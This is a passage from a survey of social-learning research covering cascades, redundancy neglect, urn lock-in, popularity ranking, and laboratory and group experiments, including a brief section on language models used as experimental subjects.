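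With two states and a finite number of options, the starting belief does not affect whether a wrong herd can form, unless it rules out one of the states. In a working paper, Kartik and colleagues conjectured a property that would have extended this result to two options and any number of states. Chen's December 2026 paper disproves the conjecture with an example. One option, again called buying, is right in states 1 and 3 and wrong in state 2, but the signals have a special shape.

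Suppose the crowd starts with probabilities of 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14 for the three states. A run of purchases raises the first and third equally, and the public belief approaches the point where all three are equally likely. At that point everyone would buy whatever their signal. Purchases become less and less informative as the belief nears that point, so the run may never end even if state 2 is true. If the starting probabilities are instead 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14, the same run makes state 1 look increasingly likely relative to both of the others. Evidence for state 2 over state 1 can be arbitrarily strong, so if state 2 is true, someone eventually declines to buy.

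Chen also shows that the trap requires an exact balance. In this example, if we exclude the beliefs from which everyone buys at once, a randomly chosen starting belief has zero probability of allowing a wrong herd. A crowd that starts close to the balance would presumably still take a long time to escape.

### Shared sources, hidden choices and partial views

Real people often draw on the same sources, so their signals are not independent. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) models this by giving each person's signal a fixed chance of repeating the previous person's, as when two investors read the same newsletter. In the worst case, every signal repeats the one before, and the whole line has only one signal between them.

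As people's signals overlap more, the probability of a wrong herd climbs and then drops suddenly, infinitely many times. People who know that earlier signals overlap need a longer run of identical choices before they ignore their own signals. Each time the required run grows by one person, people's choices reveal more signals before a herd begins, and the probability of a wrong herd drops. In some cases a little overlap is better than none. Someone who goes against ten identical choices may also be reasoning well if those ten people had much the same information.

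In other settings, people see others' outcomes but not their choices. A farmer may see a neighbour's harvest without knowing the planting technique. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, found that accurate private signals can then stop a crowd from learning, while poor ones help it. Suppose the soil suits one of two techniques, and 70% of farmers choose the right one, whichever it is. Harvests are then equally good on either type of soil, so they reveal nothing about which type it is. If private signals are poor, a slight lean in public belief makes nearly everyone use the same technique, and the harvests soon show whether it works. If signals are accurate, farmers keep choosing different techniques, and nobody can tell which one produced a good harvest.

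Their other example is vaccination. Few sick children may mean that a disease is not very infectious, or that it is highly infectious but most parents have vaccinated. Parents who all receive the same public health information can roughly guess how many others have vaccinated, but parents with separate, well-informed sources cannot. Danenberg and Wolitzky find that long-run success is high when signals are poor, falls as they improve, and rises again once they are so good that people hardly need to learn from others.

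Kartik and colleagues show that their results also hold when each person sees only the one immediately before, or only one earlier person picked at random. The results do require that people far down the line not depend on the same few early choices.

These results concern endless lines. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, asked which pattern of observation makes the last person in a finite line most accurate. In their simplest example there are three people, signals are right 90% of the time, and anyone who finds the evidence balanced chooses L. If the second person cannot see the first, the third learns both of their signals and is right 97.2% of the time. If the second can see the first, the second chooses L on either signal whenever the first has chosen L, and the third is right only 93.6% of the time.

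Showing everyone all the earlier choices can work better when some signals are much stronger than others. If people know that someone saw a long run of identical choices and still chose differently, they can infer that this person had very strong evidence. Noguchi and colleagues worked out the best arrangement for lines with an odd number of people, a few of whom receive conclusive signals. If such signals are rare enough, everyone but the last person should choose without seeing the others. As they become more common, fewer people should choose independently at the start, until it is best for everyone to see every earlier choice.

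## Theory: imitation by rule of thumb, and when an inferior option stays on top

In a cascade, rational people know that most of the choices they see are copies, so a long herd makes them no more confident than a short one. People who follow simpler rules may instead treat every earlier choice as separate evidence, or sometimes go along with the majority without asking how it formed. A crowd of such people can settle on the wrong option where rational people would find the right one.

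### Treating copies as fresh evidence

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who assume that everyone before them relied only on a private signal, a bias known as *redundancy neglect*. If a hundred diners in a row choose restaurant A, someone with this bias infers a hundred signals in its favour, while a rational observer infers about two. Eyster and Rabin think the bias arises because people fail to consider where others' opinions came from, not because they believe others ignore one another.

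In the two-option model, redundancy neglect changes how confident people are but not what they choose. With *p* at 0.7, after ten choices of H in a row, a rational observer is 75% sure that H is better, while an observer who neglects redundancy is 99.98% sure. This extra confidence means that a wrong herd is no longer fragile. A person with a private signal for L would choose L only if public news in favour of L was right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 57% in a rational herd.

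The bias also leads to wrong choices when people can show exactly how confident they are. Suppose each person announces how likely they think H is to be better. A rational person needs only the latest announcement and their own signal, because the latest announcement already sums up all earlier evidence. Someone who neglects redundancy adds up all the announcements. The third person therefore counts the first signal twice, once from the first announcement and once from the second, which already included it. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. However long the line is, the first signal gets half of the total weight and the second gets a quarter.

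A few misleading signals at the start can therefore outweigh all the later ones. Suppose H is better, but the first two people each have a signal that makes them 70% sure of L, and everyone after them has an equally strong signal for H. If people are rational, the fourth person is undecided, the fifth is 70% sure of H, and confidence in H keeps growing. If they neglect redundancy, the third person is 84% sure of L, the fourth 97% and the fifth 99.9%, even though three of the first five signals favour H.

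Eyster and Rabin simulated such lines with the signals from the earlier number-drawing example. Rational people always end up certain of the better option in this setting. When people neglected redundancy, about 11% of lines became certain of the worse option, most of them within ten people.

Rational people may often be wrong, but they are rarely both wrong and very confident. If the two options start out equally likely, the chance that a rational person becomes at least 99% sure of the wrong one is at most 1 in 99, whatever that person has seen. So rational models cannot explain a crowd that is often sure of something false, but redundancy neglect can.

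Redundancy neglect can even leave people worse off, on average, than if they had seen nobody else's choices, which never happens to rational people. In one of Eyster and Rabin's examples, the truth is either 0 or 1, and each person's loss is the fourth power of the distance between their answer and the truth. Anyone can limit the loss to 1/16 by answering ½. When people neglect redundancy, those far down the line lose about 1/9 on average, because they become certain of an answer that is wrong about a ninth of the time. If the loss is instead the square of the distance, answering ½ gives a loss of ¼, and seeing others' choices still helps them.

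More private evidence does not necessarily correct the bias either. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns forever and receive a new signal each time. Any of them could learn the truth from their own signals by ignoring the other two, but together they can still become certain of the wrong answer.

Correcting for copying is hard because it sometimes means giving an earlier opinion negative weight. Suppose Bob and Carol have each heard Ann's estimate but not each other's, and Dan hears all three. Bob's and Carol's estimates both already include Ann's evidence, so Dan should add up the evidence in those two and subtract Ann's once. For given estimates from Bob and Carol, the more strongly Ann favoured H, the less Dan should favour it. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that rational people should often go against some earlier choices in this way, and consider it unrealistic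 to expect people to allow fully for copying. However, *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which many participants who saw all earlier choices responded as rational people would, while some neglected redundancy.

### Urns and early luck

Other models leave out beliefs and assume that each person's chance of choosing an option depends only on the share of earlier people who chose it. These models can show *cumulative advantage*, in which an early lead brings further gains regardless of what caused it.

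The simplest model is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The mathematician George Pólya proved in 1931 that the share of red balls always settles, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. One urn in five ends up with more than 90% of its balls in one colour, although neither colour had an advantage at the start.

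Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, explain why. If 70% of the balls are red, the next one is red with a probability of 70%, so on average the share stays where it is. Random draws still move the share, but each new ball matters less than the one before. The tenth ball can shift it by several percentage points and the ten-thousandth by at most a hundredth of a point, so early luck decides the outcome.

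Their example is an industry that grows when existing firms spin off new ones. If every firm is equally likely to produce the next spin-off, and every spin-off stays in its parent's region, each region's share of the industry behaves like a colour in Pólya's urn. The result changes if spin-offs sometimes move. With two regions and one spin-off in ten setting up in the other region, a region with 80% of the firms gets only 74% of the new ones, so its share falls. Both regions end up with half of the industry, whichever had the early lead.

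Early leads grow if people respond more than proportionally to the size of a majority. Suppose that each newcomer asks three earlier people at random and does what most of them did. An option with a 60% share then attracts 65% of newcomers, which raises its share and attracts still more. Arthur and colleagues analyse the same rule for a chemical reaction and show that one side always ends up with almost everything.

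### Competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) applied cumulative advantage to buyers choosing between two new technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each buyer values their favourite at 2 more than the other, and every earlier purchase adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Buyers choose their favourites until one technology leads by more than 20 purchases. That lead outweighs natural preference, so everyone who arrives later buys the leader. It takes 441 purchases on average to reach this point, and the two technologies are equally likely to win.

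The most popular option may not be the one that would have served people best. Suppose all buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and that each purchase adds 0.1 to the value of A but would add 0.2 to the value of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody buys B. After a hundred purchases A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 28 if everyone had bought it.

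This lock-in is much harder to reverse than a cascade, because each purchase in Arthur's model makes the leading technology more valuable, whereas the evidence behind a cascade doesn't grow as more people join. In the last example, the first buyer would have switched to B for a subsidy of just over 2, but after 100 purchases the next buyer would need just over 12.

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur recounts that Christopher Sholes chose the QWERTY layout in 1873 to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. Employers bought it, typists learned it, and teachers taught it, so it survived after jamming was no longer a problem. Some economists doubt such stories. They argue that people usually find a way to switch to a technology they know is clearly better, and that an outcome can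 depend on history without being a mistake that anyone could have profited from correcting.

### The condition for lock-in

People who choose among songs, restaurants or answers to a factual question often gain little or nothing from agreeing with others. An inferior option may still get an early lead by luck. According to van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), that lead can last only if, at some point, the next person chooses the inferior option with a probability at least as high as its current share. If 60% of people so far have chosen it, its share rises on average when the next person has a 65% chance of choosing it, and falls when that chance is 55%, even though most new choices still go to it.

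A cascade easily meets this condition, since everyone in it chooses the leading option. Pólya's urn is exactly on the boundary, because the probability of choosing an option always equals its share. When the probability is lower than the share, the crowd corrects itself.

Van de Rijt illustrates self-correction with an option that only 15% of people would choose without seeing anyone else's choice. By accident, 95% of the early choosers pick it. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and to the crowd, 55% of them choose it, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once this second group is as large as the first, the option's overall share is 75%. Only 45% of the next group choose it, and the overall share keeps falling towards 15%.

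The correction can take a long time because each new choice makes up a smaller part of the total. Suppose the 95% share came from the first hundred people and everyone after them sees the current share. The inferior option then loses its majority after about 520 people in all, but its share does not fall to 20% until about 25,600 people have chosen. An observer who stops watching early can therefore mistake a slow correction for lock-in.

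Van de Rijt argues from experiments that social influence is usually too weak to cause lock-in. He limits this argument to situations where people can see all the options, popularity does not make an option more valuable, and nobody punishes dissent. The argument does not cover Arthur's technologies because they become more useful as more people adopt them.

### When private judgement is not enough

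Yang and Grenier (2025), in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, give an equation for how strong social influence must be to produce lock-in. If a share *x* of other people have chosen an option, the next person chooses it with probability

*P*(*x*) = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wS*(*x*).

Here *I* is the probability that a person choosing alone would pick the option, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that people give to others' choices. The function *S*(*x*) describes how someone who relied entirely on others would respond to the share:

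*S*(*x*) = *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²).

This function exaggerates majorities. Someone who relied only on others would choose an option with a 60% share 69% of the time, and one with an 80% share 94% of the time. An even split favors neither option.

Suppose 30% of people would choose the inferior option when deciding alone, so *I* is 0.3. The table shows how likely the next person is to choose it.

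| Current share of the inferior option | Next person chooses it, *w* = 0.5 | Next person chooses it, *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 8% |
| 30% | 23% | 19% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 70% | 57% | 71% |
| 80% | 62% | 78% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% |

When *w* is 0.5, the probability exceeds the share only when the share is below about 17%, the one point where the two are equal. The share therefore settles near 17%, even if it starts at 90%.

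When *w* is 0.75, the inferior option's share has two resting points, near 8% and at 75%, and a tipping point at about 62%. Below the tipping point, the share tends to move towards 8%, and above it, towards 75%. At the upper resting point, a quarter of people still choose the better option, because everyone gives some weight to their own judgement.

The same strength of influence can therefore help one crowd and harm another. If people chose alone, 30% would pick the inferior option. Social influence cuts that to 8% in crowds that start well and raises it to 75% in crowds that start badly enough.

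The worse an option is, the stronger social influence must be to keep it on top. The equation implies that an option which half of people would choose alone can hold a lasting majority once *w* exceeds 0.5. For an option that 30% would choose alone, *w* must exceed about 0.73, and for van de Rijt's 15% option, about 0.79. If *w* exceeds about 0.83, even an option that nobody would choose alone can stay on top once something such as a false popularity count gives it a large enough lead.

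These results depend on people following majorities more than in proportion to their size. If people who relied on others matched the current share, so that *S*(*x*) = *x*, the only resting point would be *I*, however strong the influence, as long as people gave their own judgement some fixed weight. Van de Rijt's example works this way, so the option's share falls to 15%. Yang and Grenier cite evidence that people do follow majorities this way, and note that earlier models of fish, honeybees and humans also have one resting point under weak influence and two under strong influence.

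### How influence grows along the line

The first person in a line has nobody to follow, and a tally of fifty choices probably carries more weight than a tally of two. Yang and Grenier therefore let *w* rise with position. Someone who has seen *i* earlier choices gives them the weight *ai*/(1 + *ai*), where a larger *a* means stronger influence. To reproduce earlier results, they set *a* to 0.33 for laboratory experiments and 0.08 for an online one. With the laboratory value, people give the tally as much weight as their own judgement after about three earlier choices, and three times as much after about nine. With the online value, these points come after about 13 and 38 choices.

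Early luck matters more as a result. If 30% of people would choose the inferior option alone, the probability that the first three all choose it is 2.7% when they choose independently, but 8.2% with the laboratory value of *a*. As the line grows, the weight on the tally approaches 1, so people who choose late follow it almost entirely. The rule gives a tally of forty choices the same weight whether the forty people chose independently or mostly followed the first two.

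Groups are less exposed to early luck if everyone answers alone before seeing the others' answers and revising. With *w* at 0.75, the inferior option moves towards the upper resting point only if it gets more than 62% of the initial answers. In a group of eleven, that means at least seven answers. If each person has a 30% chance of choosing the inferior option, this happens about 2% of the time. In Yang and Grenier's simulations, groups that answered together and then revised ended up on the wrong option less often than groups that chose in sequence.

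### Ranking by popularity

In the models so far, people see every option and differ only in how far they follow the crowd. A website that sorts items by popularity also affects which items people consider, so an inferior item can stay on top even if users don't care what others chose.

*Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) analyses an extreme case in which users respond only to an item's position, regardless of its quality. The site ranks items by past clicks. If users click the top item twice as often as the second, then once the top item is ten clicks ahead, the second has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever catching up. The order therefore changes only a limited number of times before it freezes, and every possible order is equally likely to be the final one.

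When users do respond to quality, a better item overtakes a worse one only if its advantage in quality is greater than the worse item's advantage in position. Suppose people look at the top link twice as often as the second, and 30% of those who look at the top link click it. If the second link is better, and 50% of those who look at it click, it still gets only five clicks for every six on the top link, so it stays second. It would overtake the top link only if more than 60% of those who looked at it clicked. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) proves more generally that lower-quality links can stay above better ones in the long run.

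Considering more items before choosing helps, but users can choose a good item only if they notice it. In the model in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022), each user notices a few items, which are more likely to be popular ones, and judges quality only among those. Suppose there are ten items and the chance of noticing an item first is proportional to one divided by its popularity rank. If the best item is ranked tenth, only about 3% of users consider it when each looks at one item, and about 8% when each looks at two.

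Popularity ranking can also favour an item because it has few competitors of its own kind. Suppose that 40% of users want news from one political side, which has two websites, and 60% want news from the other, which has eight. On average, each of the two sites gets 20% of the clicks and each of the eight gets 7.5%. The ranking puts the two sites at the top, where they also attract users with no strong preference. *The few-get-richer* (2019) shows that, as a result, a side can attract more total traffic by having fewer sites.

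A site could try to correct for position by giving more credit to clicks on items far down the page. But *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* points out that this may not remove the leader's advantage if popularity itself makes an item more useful, as it does for a social networking application.

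## Laboratory experiments: how much people rely on earlier choices

In a laboratory, economists know every participant's private signal and which option is right. They can check whether people ignore their own signals when the models predict it, and whether those who do are reasoning about what earlier participants knew or just counting how many chose each option.

### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the two-option model into a guessing game. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters picked an urn at random without showing which it was. In random order, six people each drew a ball, looked at it privately, put it back, and told the group which urn they guessed it came from. They earned money for guessing correctly, not for agreeing with others. Everyone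 knew that a single draw indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time.

The model predicts a cascade once the first two people make the same guess. Anderson and Holt report that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which early guesses made one possible. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later re-counted 45 of these rounds in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. A cascade held until the sixth person in 64% of them, and somebody broke one in 27%. Given the accuracy of the signals, the model implies that between 20% and 29% of cascades form on the wrong urn, depending on how people settle ties.

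Even in a cascade, people gave some weight to their own signals. They went against the crowd more than 25% of the time when the ball they drew contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when the ball agreed with it.

Subjects in this game could also behave as the model predicts without working out any probabilities, by following the crowd when it is at least two guesses ahead and their own ball otherwise. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether subjects update their beliefs as the model assumes and found little sign of it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their subjects' choices much better. That rule can still produce runs of identical guesses, because most people in a correct cascade hold a ball that agrees with it.

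### Paying for a correct majority or for agreement

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, ran the same kind of game with three payment rules. When they paid each person for a correct guess, cascades formed as before. When they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, cascades were much rarer. When they paid people more for matching the majority than for being right, cascades were again common.

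A group paid for a correct majority does best if everyone reports their own signal. The drop in cascades suggests that many subjects understood this, and that they followed others in the ordinary game because it paid them personally. The third version is like a committee whose members want their reports to match their colleagues'. Its cascades are weak evidence about learning, because a person who was sure the crowd was wrong could still earn more by joining it.

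### Longer lines

A cascade has little time to break in a line of only six people. Goeree and colleagues ran lines of 20 and 40 students at two Californian universities. Each urn held nine balls, and the signal was right five times in nine (56%) or six times in nine (67%). Subjects saw every earlier guess on a screen as it was made, and earned $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one.

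The two-option model predicts that nearly every line is in a cascade by the sixth person and that no cascade breaks. Only 25 of the 322 lines had a cascade that lasted to the end. The table gives the share of the 40-person lines in which a cascade had begun and nobody had yet broken it.

| Signal accuracy | After 6 people | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 36% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
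| 67% | 53% | 42% | 32% | 13% |

After six people, the lines with the more accurate signal looked much like Anderson and Holt's. Over 40 people, cascades kept breaking and re-forming. When signals were right 56% of the time, a line had an average of 7.5 cascades, each lasting about two choices. When signals were right 67% of the time, the average fell to 3.7 cascades, each lasting about eight choices. In another session, with signals right 75% of the time, cascades lasted to the end in 28 of 30 lines of 20 people.

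The cost of breaking a cascade probably explains much of this difference. When the evidence was balanced, 85% of subjects followed their own signal. A third person who sees two guesses for A and draws a ball that points the other way should therefore be 54% sure of A if signals are right 56% of the time, and 62% sure if they are right 67% of the time. Following the ball instead of the earlier guesses costs about 7 cents on average with the 56% signals and about 22 cents with the 67% signals.

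Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer when mistakes cost more. If π is the probability that A is correct given everything a person knows, that person guesses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π))),

where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. With their estimate of λ = 4.23, someone who is 60% sure of A guesses it 70% of the time, and someone who is 90% sure guesses it 97% of the time. People in the model also know that others choose this way. They can therefore learn from a break, since someone with a contrary signal is more likely to go against the crowd. In the experiment, 84% of those who broke a cascade did hold a contrary signal. Every choice reveals something, so in a long enough line the public belief approaches the truth.

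Cascades corrected themselves to some extent, but slowly. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one formed on the right urn in a little over 21% of cases and on the same wrong urn in the rest. Correct cascades that broke were followed by wrong ones less than 6% of the time, so later cascades were right more often than earlier ones. In two lines, everyone guessed wrong.

Longer cascades were also less likely to break, whereas in the two-option model length makes no difference. Subjects would trust a long run more if they overlooked that later choices in it mostly copy earlier ones. But rational people who knew that others sometimes break cascades would also trust it more, because each person who could have broken the cascade and didn't is some evidence that it is right. Subjects' guesses between two options cannot show which explanation is correct.

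### Whether people follow when it pays

Goeree and colleagues' model fitted their experimental data much better when it allowed subjects to overweight their own signal, a single ball. Subjects treated that ball as if it were about two and a half balls. When the signal was right 67% of the time, they treated it as if it were right 85% of the time.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, looked for the same error in 13 experiments based on the two-option model. The theory's rule for when to follow the crowd is reliable only if everyone earlier reasoned correctly, so he used the actual outcomes in the experiments to determine which choice was better. For example, if many people drew a *b* ball after seeing the guesses A, A, B, A, and the urn was A in 60% of those cases, then A was the better guess.

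A person who wants to be right should go against their own signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average subject in Weizsäcker's study did so only when the signal was at least twice as likely to be wrong as right. When subjects should have followed others against their own signal, they stuck with their signal more often than not, and so gave up a substantial part of their possible earnings.

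The size of this effect is disputed. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) used a larger dataset and a modified method, and found that people overweight their own signals by less than Weizsäcker had estimated. When a particular history of guesses occurred only a few times, it is also hard to estimate from past results which guess pays more, because chance strongly affects small samples.

Like overconfidence in the theoretical models, this reluctance to follow hurts the person who goes against a cascade but helps those who choose later. Market professionals seem to manage this trade-off better than students. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) had professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade play the urn game, and they joined fewer wrong cascades than students did.

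### Trusting oneself too much or the crowd too much

People who overweight their own signal follow others too little, while those who neglect redundancy, forgetting that earlier choices may copy one another, become too confident in the crowd. A guess between two options doesn't show this difference, so some experimenters ask people how sure they are. Çelen and Kariv had subjects report beliefs as well as choices, and gave them signals that varied continuously.

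Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and people announce how likely they think A is. The first two people have signals for A and announce 70% and 84%. The third has a signal for B, which cancels one of the two, so the correct announcement is 70%. A third person who neglects redundancy counts the first signal twice and announces 84%. One who counts their own signal as two announces 50%.

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) used such a design in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*. Subjects took turns stating a belief about the value of a good after seeing the earlier statements and a private signal. Their answers fitted a model in which people overrate their own signals, but not a model of redundancy neglect.

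De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) asked the second person in each line for a belief after seeing the first person's statement, and again after receiving a private signal. People gave the signal the right weight when it agreed with their first belief, and too much weight when the two conflicted. In the urn game, the choice to join a cascade matters only when a person's ball contradicts the crowd, so the pooled experiments measured overweighting where it is strongest.

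Redundancy neglect does appear when avoiding it takes more work. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) gave each person a number and asked them to estimate the total of everyone's numbers so far. When people went one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the latest estimate. Neglect appeared in another version, where four people answered at once in each round after seeing all the answers from earlier rounds.

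Suppose everyone's number is 1. The first four people each answer 1. The next four each add their own number to those four answers and answer 5. Someone in the third round sees eight answers that add to 24, although the eight numbers behind them add to 8. To get 8, that person has to take the second round's total of 20 and subtract the first round's total of 4 three times. Few subjects subtracted anything. On average, subjects would have done much better using only their own number, so this is one of the few experiments in which seeing others' answers made people worse off.

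How much people rely on earlier choices also depends on how much of the record they see. In most urn experiments, subjects can err only by following too little, because following is never clearly wrong once one option leads. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck designed a game in which people could also follow too much in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. Subjects decided whether to invest in a project, with a private signal that was right 70% of the time. They saw how many earlier people had invested, but not how many had declined, and they did not know their own place in the line. Similarly, an entrepreneur considering a new technology may see which firms adopted it but not which ones considered and rejected it.

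In a group of ten, a rational person with a bad signal should invest once at least four others have. In a group of 19, the threshold is seven. A person with a good signal should never decline just because nobody has invested yet. If everyone declined on seeing a count of zero, the count would always be zero and people could learn nothing about the project from it.

Subjects who saw many earlier investments still gave their own bad signal too much weight, as in earlier experiments. But in groups of 10 and 19, subjects who saw no earlier investments usually declined to invest, and so gave their own signal too little weight. Rational players would have invested almost 60% of the time, but the subjects invested at most 40% of the time.

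That second error can do little harm. If everyone else follows their own signal, then for a person in a group of ten who has a good signal and sees no investments, investing is the right choice only 51% of the time. But many of the others were also holding back, so the lack of investments was weaker evidence and the mistake did more harm. People therefore often, but not always, give their own signal too much weight. When the record of earlier choices is hard to interpret, they may read too much into it.

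### Imitation when others know nothing extra

In all these games, other people's choices matter because they reveal hidden signals. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, asked whether imitation helps when nothing is hidden. Their subjects, in groups of eight, guessed the identity of a single urn 20 times and drew a new ball after each guess. The ball matched the urn 60% of the time. Across all versions of the game, 606 people took part.

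In one version, everyone saw all the balls the group had drawn. In another, everyone also saw all the earlier guesses. The guesses added no evidence, so a rational person would do equally well in both versions. Someone who neglected this redundancy would do worse in the second, because they would count a ball again each time a guess reflected it.

People guessed correctly more often when they also saw other people's guesses. They relied on those guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were nearly equal, which is when counting them is hardest. People who scored high and low on a short intelligence test relied on others to a similar extent, and both groups gained. This is probably because people make different mistakes in reading the same table, so the majority's reading is better than most individual readings.

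Two further versions hid the other members' balls. People who saw only their own balls did significantly worse than people who also saw the others' guesses, although it is difficult to infer the balls from the guesses. Larger groups did better than groups of four when everything was public. When people saw the others' guesses but not their balls, the two group sizes did equally well, which fits theoretical work showing that there is a limit to how fast people can learn this way, however many take part.

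Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found no significant benefit from seeing a partner's guesses in groups of two. With only one partner, there is no majority to smooth out errors. Agranov and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that group size matters.

### What the urn leaves out

Laboratory experiments can show why people follow others, because the experimenter can change the reward, the visible record or the signal while holding everything else fixed.

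These experiments are limited because subjects know things that people outside the laboratory do not. They know the contents of the urns, so they know that everyone's signal is equally accurate, how accurate it is, and that one of two answers is correct. A lender on Prosper knew none of this. If people overrate their own evidence when its accuracy is printed on the screen, urn experiments cannot show whether they would overrate it more when they have to judge its accuracy themselves, or would defer to a crowd they imagine to be better informed.

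The stakes are also small. Agranov and colleagues paid $20 for a correct guess and $5 for a wrong one, but only for one guess picked at random from 200, so a correct guess added about 7.5 cents to expected pay compared with a wrong one. Subjects who find careful thought tiring may reasonably skip it for that sum. With more at stake, they might make fewer of the careless mistakes that break cascades, and wrong cascades could then last longer than they did in Goeree and colleagues' lines. The students also had no reputation to protect, and with only two options on the screen, they could not overlook one.

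### Bots and language models as participants

Some experimenters replace the crowd with programmed players to control exactly what each person sees. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, had 1,997 people play 11 rounds against 20 bots in a game where the less popular of two options paid more. The share of bots choosing one option, which the game presented as cooperation, rose gradually from 10% to 90%. About 30% of the participants moved with the majority, at a cost to themselves, and 50% moved against it. Telling half of the participants that the other players were bots changed their choices by only about one percentage point. Bots have no private evidence about the payoffs, so this result suggests that people followed them out of habit or confusion about the rules. The instructions did not state plainly that the minority option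 paid more. Someone who learned in the early rounds that cooperating paid more, and switched to it just as that stopped being true, would also count as a follower.

Other studies use language models as subjects. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) showed a model one peer's answer to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether the model changed its own. When the peer gave the model's second-ranked answer, the model switched 48% of the time, and it switched most often when it had been unsure. Accuracy on factual questions fell, partly because the design made the peer's answer wrong whenever the model's first answer was right. Such results are a poor guide to how people behave. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict the direction of the effect in 30 classic social experiments and then act as the participants. The best model predicted the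 direction correctly 92% of the time, but when it acted as the participants, it reproduced the effect 66% of the time and reversed it 21% of the time. In the seven experiments closest to herding, which covered networks, communication and collective intelligence, the eight models together reversed the human result almost as often as they reproduced it.

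## Experiments on groups: whether seeing earlier answers makes the majority more accurate

The urn experiments show how one person weighs other people's guesses, but they provide less evidence on whether a group decides better when its members can see one another's answers. To test this, experimenters have to give the same questions to groups that see earlier answers and groups that do not, then compare how often the majority is correct.

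### Thirty questions, answered in turn

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Frey and van de Rijt ran this comparison in eight laboratory sessions. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers. In the influence condition, people answered one after another and saw how many people before them had picked each answer. In the independent condition, they saw no one else's answers. The questions covered visual comparisons, art, equations, history and geometry, such as which of two lines was longer or whether Germany invaded Denmark in 1939 or 1940.

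Frey and van de Rijt measured a question's difficulty, *d*, by the share of people who got it wrong when answering alone. Their main analysis covers the 25 questions with *d* below one half. On those questions, people answering alone were right 71% of the time, and the majority of their group was right in 179 of 200 cases (90%). In groups whose members saw the running tally, the majority was right in 160 of 200 cases (80%). The groups answering alone did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other.

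In this experiment, seeing the tally of earlier answers made individuals more accurate but the majority less accurate, as the simple cascade model and Mann's model both predict.

Yang and Grenier use an example with three groups of three people to show how seeing earlier answers can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. When everyone answers alone, two members of each group are right and one is wrong, so six of the nine answers and all three majorities are correct. Now suppose that people answer in turn and see earlier answers. In the first two groups, someone who is right goes first, and the member who would have been wrong copies that answer. This adds two correct answers but no correct majorities, since both majorities were already right. In the third group, the person who is wrong goes first and one of the others copies that answer, leaving only one correct answer.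 Seven of the nine answers are now correct, but only two of the three majorities are.

Yang and Grenier compare this to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts so that one party wastes votes on seats it would have won anyway. Similarly, the extra correct answers go to groups whose majority would have been correct without them.

### How strongly people followed the tally

Frey and van de Rijt estimate from their laboratory experiment that someone with an even chance of answering correctly when 40% of the earlier answers were right would have a 67% chance when 60% were right. In a second experiment, held online with groups of 15, the estimate is about 62%. The spread between people in the online experiment was as large as the estimated effect, which would mean that roughly one person in six leaned away from the majority.

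The online experiment also had groups of 100. The tally influenced the first fifty people in each of these groups as much as it did people in the groups of 15, and it influenced the second fifty about as much as it did people in the laboratory. People therefore seem to trust a tally more when it counts more people, as Yang and Grenier's model assumes.

Payment also mattered in the groups of 15, where people who earned money only for their own correct answers followed the tally less than people on a scheme that mixed individual and group rewards. Hung and Plott found the reverse with urns, where paying everyone for a correct majority made people report their own signals. A question about baroque architecture doesn't come with a signal to report, and someone who wants the group to do well may think that the others know better.

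### Early mistakes in lines of a hundred

In the longer lines, Frey and van de Rijt found that later people eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones a wrong majority showed no tendency to shrink. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a news item from van de Rijt's university, EUI, puts this more strongly, saying that if the first couple of people got a difficult question wrong, the mistaken majority was still there after 100 people.

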